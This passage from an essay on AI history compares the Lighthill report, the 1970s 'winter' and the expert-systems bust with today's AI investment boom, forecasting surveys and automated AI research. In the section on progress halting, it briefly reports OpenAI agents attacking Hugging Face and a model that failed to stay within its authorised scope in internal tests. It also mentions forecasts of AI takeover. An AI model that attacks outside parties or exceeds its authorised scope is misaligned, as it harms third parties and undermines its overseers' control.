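In Britain the decision belonged to the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science. Researchers were applying for more and more money, and Edinburgh, the leading British centre, wanted the American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council's head, Brian Flowers, asked for a report to help decide such requests. He chose James Lighthill to write it, an eminent applied mathematician who worked on fluids and had no background in AI. Lighthill spent thirty-nine days on the report and charged £491.40, according to the notes to Agar's *What is science for?* (2020).

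The *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, published Lighthill's survey with replies from other scientists. He divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and robot building, which its supporters presented as a bridge between the other two. He thought the work on automation and the nervous system had produced respectable but disappointing results. For automation, the fair comparison was with conventional engineering, and AI did badly. For example, a British firm had built an automatic landing system with conventional control methods, and regulators had certified it after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million.

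He was much harsher about the bridge. He thought robots that stacked blocks or solved puzzles had contributed too little to either side to justify their cost, which made him doubt that AI was a single field. He praised Winograd's SHRDLU highly but remarked that "one swallow does not make a summer". As a mathematician, he singled out one general cause of the disappointments, the failure to recognise what combinatorial explosion implied.

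Broken promises do appear in Lighthill's argument. He wrote that inflated predictions had embarrassed most people in the field. In 1972, respected scientists were still writing to him predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines that exceeded human intelligence by 2000, so he thought it wise to check what had become of earlier predictions. He half conceded that a programme's results matter more than its publicity, but he thought that people who were still making wild predictions had invited a comparison between past predictions and results.

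The council and Lighthill had other motives too. Agar found that the council steered Lighthill at the outset, although the report looked independent, and that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh goes further and writes that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Michie's group did a lot of research and little teaching, and attracted publicity, which other departments resented. The same evidence might have led to a different result with another reviewer or a less prominent laboratory.

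McCarthy complained that if one took Lighthill's three categories seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". He objected that AI studies intelligence as a subject of its own, whether or not it helps engineers or biologists. Michie defended his laboratory's record and, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), argued for more money, but this did him little good. A much later overview, which accompanies Lighthill's report online, describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. It gives no total for the lost funding, which is hard to estimate because some of it was grants that were never made.

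In 1982 Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, changed his mind. He and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer wrote that Edinburgh needed a significant upgrade of its staff and facilities. AI then became part of the Alvey programme, a large government effort to catch up in computing.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh thinks not. His figures for the field as a whole are the membership numbers of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

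| | SIGART members |
|---|---|
| 1969 | About 620 |
| 1973 | 1,241 |
| Mid-1978 | 3,500 |

SIGART's membership grew by roughly 19 per cent a year before Lighthill's report and by 23 per cent a year after it, during what people usually describe as the worst part of the AI winter. The ACM grew by less than 50 per cent over the same nine years, so SIGART was not simply growing along with the ACM. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s.

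Nils Nilsson's history of the field supports this too. He described 1975 to 1985 as boom years, even though he had experienced a cut himself at SRI, where ARPA ended funding for the robot Shakey.

Neither piece of evidence measures funding. A laboratory can lose half its budget while thousands of people subscribe to a newsletter about its work. Joining an interest group also took little effort, and many members worked in other fields and only thought that AI might be relevant to them. Haigh accepts that the most prominent laboratories may have suffered, and suggests that the story of a winter caught on because people from those laboratories gave the keynote talks and wrote the memoirs. His figures do rule out a general collapse of interest. The funding cuts were separate events, severe in British AI and American machine translation, and patchier at the laboratories that DARPA supported.

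### Expert systems

The boom of the early 1980s depended on a more modest promise. An expert system applied rules collected from specialists to one narrow task. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules, and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford researcher who did most to promote the method, held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional's decisions, but he did not promise a machine that could do the rest of the professional's job.

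The best-known commercial example was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers could order a VAX computer in many configurations, and an order might leave out a cable or include more parts than the cabinet could hold. R1 turned each order into a complete and workable design. A simplified rule might be to add a controller if the order includes a disk drive and no controller has a free connection. The first version had 480 rules. They were specific enough that R1 seldom had to undo a choice and try another, so it largely avoided combinatorial explosion. DEC claimed that R1 and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

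Companies set up AI groups, and new firms sold them software and special workstations for running Lisp, the usual programming language for AI. Governments joined in, in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan begun in 1982 to build computers that reasoned with logic and conversed in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned to present the project as a threat to American industry. Britain responded with the Alvey programme and the European Community with ESPRIT. DARPA's response, the Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983, was the most ambitious, and its goals included a vehicle that could drive itself. It added about $1 billion to spending on computer research over ten years.

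### The panel of 1984

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel discussion held at the main American AI conference in 1984, when funding was still plentiful. Drew McDermott of Yale, who had complained years before about the name "General Problem Solver", chaired the panel. (R1's designer, who was also on the panel, was a different McDermott.) The chairman spoke of "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. He described a worst case for 1989, which he said some people were calling the "AI Winter", in which DARPA's vehicles would fail, the Japanese government would give up on computing, every startup would go bankrupt, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the term AI. He did not think this scenario, or even a milder one, was very likely.

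Roger Schank, also of Yale, said it might come about because large companies were opening AI groups faster than anyone could train people to staff them. The groups would disappoint, and the companies' presidents would complain about the wasted millions to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense. Schank admitted that he had overpromised too. When a colleague warned him about it ten years earlier, he had replied that he thought he could do what he promised in ten years. He told the audience that he had not.

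Ron Ohlander of DARPA was more confident. He said that the people in charge of the government's AI programmes were level-headed, and that government funding was hard to start but likely to continue once started. His prediction held for about three years, until DARPA abandoned the flagship vehicle at the end of 1987. DARPA later moved its computing effort towards fast numerical calculation. Technical failure was only part of the reason, since budget cuts under President Reagan contributed and work on speech recognition had gone well.

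The commercial side collapsed because expert systems cost too much to maintain. Companies that bought them to replace scarce specialists had to hire other scarce specialists to update the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, which DEC could easily justify if it was really saving $40 million, as it claimed. A smaller firm with only one or two systems could not spread the cost as DEC did. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations became fast enough to run Lisp, so companies no longer needed to buy special ones.

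McDermott's unlikely scenario proved fairly accurate, with exceptions. Japan's project ran its full course to 1992, though it didn't produce the machines it had aimed for, and some AI companies survived. Many researchers did change the names of their projects. Haigh points out that the work on neural networks that led to today's systems continued under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". He considers this the real AI winter and says it lasted two decades.

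The bust of the 1980s therefore came from customers who stopped buying a tool when it did not pay, not from the predictions of Simon and Minsky. Relational databases, which store records in linked tables, were another bold idea that moved from university and company laboratories into startups at about this time. They paid off for customers, and the companies that sold them prospered.

### Who pays now

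Most of the money for AI today comes from companies, and the amounts are far larger than even the Strategic Computing Initiative's funding. Some of the figures are much more reliable than others.

- Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. After their first-quarter results they planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, by Tom's Hardware (2026). The 2025 spending appears in audited accounts. The 2026 figure is a plan, and Amazon and Alphabet raised theirs again in July. Neither figure is for AI alone.
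- OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024, as Sherwood News (2026) reported from the company's finance chief. In August 2026 The Business Times put it above $40 billion. On 29 September Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. All of these are unaudited.
- Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to one source who spoke to Reuters. This is also unaudited.

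Annualised revenue is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve. A company that sells $5 billion of services in September has an annualised revenue of $60 billion, even if it sold far less in January and loses customers in October. The figure also leaves out costs, so it doesn't show whether the company makes a profit. OpenAI's annualised revenue reportedly rose from $40 billion to $70 billion in under seven weeks, which is so fast that the two figures may be based on different definitions.

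In the 1960s, a new director at one agency could change a whole laboratory's prospects. No single official now has that power over AI, but funding is still concentrated, since four companies account for much of the construction and a handful of AI developers for much of the demand. The present boom is more like that of the 1980s than that of the 1960s, because private buyers are paying for something they expect to be useful now.

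### Is it a bubble?

In an investment bubble, people pay far more for assets than the assets' future income can justify, usually because they expect to sell them at a higher price. The best reason to suspect one is how much the companies are spending. If the four companies spent the whole $725 billion on equipment that lasts five years, they would have to earn $145 billion a year just to recover that one year's spending. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported revenues total about $135 billion a year, and only part of that goes to these four companies for computing. The comparison is rough, because the four also use their data centres for advertising, shopping and other customers, and because buildings last longer than chips. But they will also have to recover the next year's spending.

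Customers' gains are also uneven. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were using AI agents at scale, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Many companies that bought expert-system software in the 1980s were similarly disappointed, because they struggled to develop the skills to use it well.

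Some of the money also returns to the companies that invest it. In September 2025 Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys many Nvidia chips through its suppliers. Such a deal can be sound, but it makes demand look stronger than it would be if customers paid only from their own income.

But buyers are spending real money, and the amount has risen very fast. Even the lower figure for OpenAI is about twice what the company reported for 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that his company had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, and that in the first quarter they grew at an annualised rate of about eighty times. That rate assumes the quarter's growth continues for a full year, which nobody should expect. If he is right, Anthropic was short of computing power rather than customers. Fortune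 reported in August that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $96.2 billion in July, more than double the figure a year earlier. The four large builders also have profitable businesses outside AI, so they could survive a bad investment that would have ruined a maker of Lisp workstations, although several have borrowed to build data centres.

Investors were still optimistic at the end of September. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The new valuation would be 20 times its annualised revenue if the Axios figure is right, and about 35 times if revenue is still near $40 billion. The argument depends largely on whether customers will keep spending more once they have had time to measure what they gain. Audited accounts would help, and OpenAI will have to publish them if it sells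 shares to the public.

The case for a bubble looks strong enough that a sharp fall in prices would not be surprising, but the revenue is too large to dismiss the boom as hype. Railways and the internet were useful, yet many of their early investors lost their money.

### A crash is different from a halt

Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares lost more than three-quarters of its value. But internet use kept growing, and later companies were able to cheaply use cables laid by companies that had gone bankrupt. AI research also continued after the crash of the late 1980s. DARPA's cancelled vehicle programme had paid for work at Carnegie Mellon that later developers of self-driving cars built on. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in the middle of what Haigh calls the winter.

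A crash now could slow research more than the one in the 1980s did. Someone with a good idea in 1990 could often test it on a workstation, but the developers of the largest models need new data centres costing billions, and they rely on investors to pay for them before the income arrives. If the investors left, the next generation of models would probably come later. The existing data centres would remain, and their owners would have a strong incentive to rent them out cheaply, which would help researchers who can't afford them today. The crash would also push developers to get more from the same hardware.

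Progress can also stop while money is plentiful. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. In September it stopped more of its training after another incident. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The next day Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking $30 billion.

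## How do today's expectations compare with those of the 1950s and 1960s?

Only a handful of founders made bold forecasts, and they may not have spoken for their colleagues. In the earliest survey of the field, in 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported their answers before the publication of Lighthill's report, which badly harmed Michie's own laboratory.

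By Muehlhauser's reading of the Michie poll, 27 per cent of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so these bands are imprecise. Someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years, for example, may have rounded up to 50. She puts the median answer at 50 years, which is longer than in almost all the surveys between then and 2015. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that it isn't clear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

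When Grace wrote, only the most optimistic group's forecast had failed. The fifty years ended in 2022 without a machine of adult human level, so nearly 60 per cent of the respondents had expected one too soon. The other 42 per cent gave no date by which they expected one.

Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how sure they were. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and he could only record samples of opinion. About half of those who answered the question on the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs chose "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". The tone of a second study from the period was no more excited. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked AI experts when particular products would appear,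 and described machines as "still remote" from the complexity of human thought. Forecasts then became rare. The collection Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on extrapolating computing power.

### Surveys and panels today

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the 1,580 respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. This standard is stricter than human-level AI because it includes physical work. For the same question, the forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

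The figure is not comparable with the percentages from 1972. In Michie's poll, 27 per cent of respondents picked 20 years or less. AI Impacts asks each researcher about probabilities, for example the years by which the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent, then fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. If all 67 scientists in 1972 had thought there was a 27 per cent chance within 20 years, none of them would have chosen 20 years as a best guess. AI Impacts also tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to say when such machines become feasible, whether or not anyone adopts them (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

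The answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2098. The two answers are inconsistent, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. The gap was even wider in 2016, when the two dates were 2061 and 2138. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suspects that many respondents had never thought about the question in those terms and formed an opinion on the spot.

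A single year also does not show how unsure the researchers are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two years instead, each with its probability. Combining the questions about tasks and occupations, it puts the chance of full automation becoming feasible at 20 per cent by 2048 and 80 per cent by 2103.

The sample may be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. On the other hand, AI Impacts contacted people who had published at six academic venues, where the leading AI companies publish less than they used to. Only 10 per cent of those contacted replied, and their answers date from December 2024, so they don't reflect later developments.

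The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more cautious forecasts from a more recent panel, which answered in April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

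The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it does not mean that "experts expect AGI in 2050". Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 50 per cent chance that it comes by 2050. Her overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent only in some later year, when the conditional probability has risen to 62.5 per cent. This example is only a rough guide to the whole panel, because the published figures are medians of separate answers. Simon's prediction of "within twenty years", or by 1980, had no such condition and no probability, so it was a much stronger claim than the panel's.

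Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting, has two popular questions about general AI, and Alexander describes what each requires. For the easier one, a system must pass an American college-entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires expert knowledge of every subject, enough coding skill to pass a job interview, and the ability to build a Lego set. Both also require the system to pass for human in conversation and explain its choices. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. A system could pass all these tests and still be unable to do many people's jobs, which partly explains why the dates are so early.

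Between 1 and 9 October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, gives the poll's definition of AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the respondents, 22 per cent said AGI already exists, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five. Yet 52 per cent thought it needs a fundamental breakthrough. These percentages total more than 100, so at least 19 of the 103 must think both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI is here or less than about five years away. The sample was small and recruited by a news site, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

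### The people building the systems

In the 1960s the best-known forecasters were building the programs they made predictions about, and many of today's boldest forecasters also build AI systems. They run companies that need investors, as the field's founders needed grants.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies set ambitious targets partly to organise their own work. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said when he announced the target that the company might fail completely. The target is a plan, as the Dartmouth proposal was, but with a date attached.

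In May 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. That leaves a roughly 40 per cent chance that it happens later or never, so the absence of such a system in 2029 would not by itself show that Clark was wrong. His colleague Dario Amodei has been vaguer. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* said that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Like "may" in Minsky's 1961 forecast, "could" presents the outcome as possible without saying how likely it is.

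The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has publicly moved its dates both later and earlier. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI fully automating coding in 2027 and then accelerating AI research. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, moved full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expected smaller gains in research speed before that point. HotNews.ro gave the new dates as the early 2030s for coding and 2034 for superintelligence. During 2026 the group moved its dates earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November update, whose title includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

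Forecasts swing like this partly because of the method. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI can now do tasks that take a person a week, and wants to know when it will do tasks that take a working year. Those tasks are about fifty times as long, which is between five and six doublings. That would take just under two years if the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, but more than three years if it doubles every seven. A few new data points can shift an estimate from one rate to the other.

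The November update was one of several reactions to a report from inside Anthropic by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave three lectures that month. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises them: Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz finds the move towards shorter forecasts reasonable but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if it had still not happened by the end of 2028.

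### The doubters

Few of today's prominent sceptics argue, as Taube did, that machines can't be intelligent. They mostly doubt the method or the date.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. One of his arguments compares the data a child sees with the text used to train a model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That makes roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Reading that text aloud would take hundreds of thousands of years. LeCun concludes that machines need to learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data. His figures show that text is a small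 part of what people take in, but not that the rest is necessary for intelligence. People who are blind from birth grow up just as intelligent without visual data, though LeCun could reply that they still have touch, hearing and a body.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for decades that neural networks are reliable on inputs close to their training examples but much less reliable on inputs further from them, and that they need to be combined with explicit symbols. He dismissed *AI 2027* as "a work of fiction", according to HotNews.ro, and in September 2026 Expansión reported that he disputed the claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI. His position allows for AI systems that are brilliant at many things, so another record test score does not refute it, and it is hard to say which result would.

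Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AGI is about a decade away. He had worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, where an impressive demonstration came years before a dependable product. He described the work in between as a "march of nines", in which going from 90 to 99 per cent reliability takes about as much effort as going from 99 to 99.9. The nines matter because errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish a ten-step job without a mistake 35 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will do so 90 per cent of the time. Someone who has watched the system do single steps well could easily think it was nearly ready.

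The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. Productivity rose only when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, some forty years after the first power stations. In 1960, Simon had similarly distinguished what machines could technically do from the work people would go on doing.

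Someone could accept all of this about factories and offices and still agree with Clark, because an AI company that uses its own models for research does not have to wait for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of the knowledge AI would need comes from using it in the world, which takes time, and that a very capable system in a laboratory does not automatically gain power outside it. So the dispute with Clark depends heavily on how far AI research can advance without the rest of the economy, and forecasts of general capability, like those on Metaculus, don't settle it.

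### How far away, and how sure

The table gives the distance from the date of each forecast, so that 1960 and 2026 can stand side by side.

| Forecaster and date | What has to exist | Years away | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Machines that can do any work a man can do | 20 | None |
| Computer scientists, 1972 | Adult human-level intelligence | 50 (middle answer) | None |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 18 | 50 per cent |
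| The same researchers | Machines that could take over every occupation | 74 | 50 per cent |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical occupations | 24 | 50 per cent, if it comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI that passes the harder set of tests | 6 | 50 per cent |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that builds its successor without people | About 2½ | About 60 per cent |

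Simon's forecast of twenty years falls between the first of the researchers' two answers and the panel's. These numbers give some support to the complaint that AI is always twenty years away. Alexander mentions a joke version called Platt's Law, which says that forecasters always put transformative AI about thirty years away. A date that far off still interests people, with little risk of embarrassing the forecaster.

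But the AI Impacts surveys don't follow Platt's Law. Respondents' 50 per cent date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, so the distance shrank by 27 years in eight. Good's forecasts moved later instead, with the middle of his range going from 1979 to 1994 between 1959 and 1970. The shrinking distance in the surveys doesn't prove that the goal is near, since a whole field can become excited together.

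The timelines in the boldest forecasts are also much shorter than they used to be. Apart from the disputed quotation in *Life*, the most optimistic hope on record from the 1960s was to achieve general intelligence within a decade, which Moravec attributed to McCarthy. Karpathy, whom people now consider a sceptic, also estimates about a decade. Nobody of comparable standing in 1965 seems to have thought that machines might match people in every kind of intellectual work within two years.

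In both periods a confident minority attracted most of the attention, while the broader field expected a longer wait. Today's opinions range far more widely, from respondents who say AGI already exists to those who say it never will. Part of that spread comes from definitions, since two questions put to the same researchers produced forecasts 56 years apart. Today's definitions are at least explicit enough that a judge can check whether an AI system has assembled the Lego set, whereas people could disagree about whether Minsky's "few compartments of intellect" forecast had come true. But a system could pass the test without having the ability people cared about, as happened with chess.

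A stated probability is more precise than a word like "substantial", which in 1972 could have meant one chance in twenty or one in two. In the 2024 survey, the researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10 per cent, and the mean was 18 per cent. These numbers are still opinions, as Michie said of his poll. But unlike statements such as "I am convinced", probabilities can be checked if the same people make enough forecasts, by seeing whether events they call 60 per cent likely happen about 60 per cent of the time.

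### Machines that improve themselves

Self-improvement was one of the seven topics in the Dartmouth proposal, and Good based his forecasts of an "explosion" on it. The reasoning has hardly changed since then, but the idea has become much more central to the field. The neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Clark and with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. In a September 2026 essay that mainly called for a slower pace, Amodei wrote that this kind of self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

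Researchers' opinions still differ by workplace. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The people at the companies may know more about their own progress, or they may be more exposed to each other's enthusiasm, and interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

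The main difference from Good's day is that there is now something to measure. Programmers in the 1950s already had tools that wrote part of their programs. IBM's FORTRAN, released in 1957, turned formulas into machine instructions, which people called "automatic programming". It saved a great deal of labour, but a person still decided what to compute and why. A measure of self-improvement therefore has to cover more than how much code a machine writes. This is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's June 2026 statement that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May.

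Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, tries to measure more of the research. By this index, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. If the models overrate their own contributions, the share is too high. A constant bias would not by itself produce such a steep rise, but the rating models may also have changed in those six months.

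Even if the 26 per cent figure were accurate, it would not imply an explosion. If the index measured working time, and Claude did its share instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would take 74 per cent of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Automating 90 per cent would make it ten times as fast. Most of the gain would come from automating the last human tasks, which are presumably the hardest to automate.

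For self-improvement to sustain itself, each gain also has to produce another at least as large. Suppose a new model speeds up research by 20 per cent, the faster research leads to a model that adds 10 points, and the next model adds 5. If this halving continues, the total levels off at 40 per cent. If the gains were 20, 24 and 29 instead, they would keep growing until something else ran out, such as chips or time to run experiments. Good assumed that the gains would grow, but he had no data on whether they would.

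The evidence from 2026 shows that AI has partly automated research, with people still involved. OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and according to Help Net Security more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that they had given agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results of both case studies.

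By late November, a personal blog post titled *2027* had reported that OpenAI rated its new model Astra 6.2 "High" for self-improvement in a document released on 17 November. In the 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework, "High" meant that a model helped as much as giving every researcher at the company a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", covered fully automated AI research.

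## What is different about AI now?

Early AI programs followed rules that people wrote by hand, ran on machines that were far too slow, and mostly worked on problems their makers had chosen. Anyone who thinks today's forecasts deserve more trust than Simon's needs to show that these conditions have changed. Most have, though some of the changes matter less than they first appear.

### The perceptron

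Some people at Dartmouth already wanted machines to learn. In the notes that Solomonoff reproduces, Arthur Samuel is "entirely interested in the learning problem, not so much in checkers". But Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo who wasn't at the workshop, designed the best-known learning machine of the 1950s.

In July 1958 Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which paid for his work, showed reporters a perceptron that ran as a program on an IBM 704. They fed it cards with squares marked on the left or right, and after about fifty trials it began to tell them apart. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence." It also reported a prediction that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech into another language.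 More than sixty years later, phones do much of this with neural networks.

A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. If it wrongly answers no, the training procedure raises the weights of the inputs that were on, and if it wrongly answers yes, the procedure lowers them. Rosenblatt and others proved that if some set of weights gives the right answer for every training example, this procedure will find one, so nobody has to know in advance what rule separates the yes cases from the no cases.

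For some jobs, however, no set of weights works. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs and should answer yes only when exactly one is on. Either input alone has to produce a yes, so each weight must be above the threshold. With both inputs off, the total is zero and the answer has to be no, so the threshold can't be negative. The sum of the two weights is therefore also above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved much more general results of this kind. For example, if each part of a perceptron receives only a small area of a picture, the perceptron cannot always determine whether a figure is all in one piece.

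An extra layer solves the two-input problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a final unit outputs yes if the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody had a good way to train the middle units, because it was unclear which of them had caused a wrong answer. They guessed that research on more layers would prove "sterile".

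Neural networks were already losing money and students to symbolic AI when the book came out. It probably sped up their decline, though people often say it killed them. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that others had found earlier. It works backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight in every layer contributed, then changes each weight slightly. Within a few years, networks could read handwritten postcodes, but most researchers lost interest again in the 1990s.

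Neural networks came back in 2012. In a contest to name the objects in photographs, a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton failed to give the right answer in five guesses for 15 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26 per cent for the best rival. It was trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures in under a week, using two chips made for video games. Backpropagation, the training method, was at least 26 years old by then, but researchers in 1986 had lacked so many labelled pictures and such fast chips.

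Nobody now has to write down how to recognise a cup, so one of the main causes of the early failure is gone. Expert opinion is less reassuring, because most leading researchers in 1969 were wrong about which approach would lead anywhere, and today most of the funding goes to a single approach. LeCun and Marcus may be wrong about its limits, but they can fairly point out that the field has agreed on the wrong method before.

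### Scaling laws and the bitter lesson

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward rather than by example), published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helps for a while and then holds them back. General methods that improve with more computing, namely search and learning, do better in the end. He called the lesson bitter because these methods beat the ones researchers preferred. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

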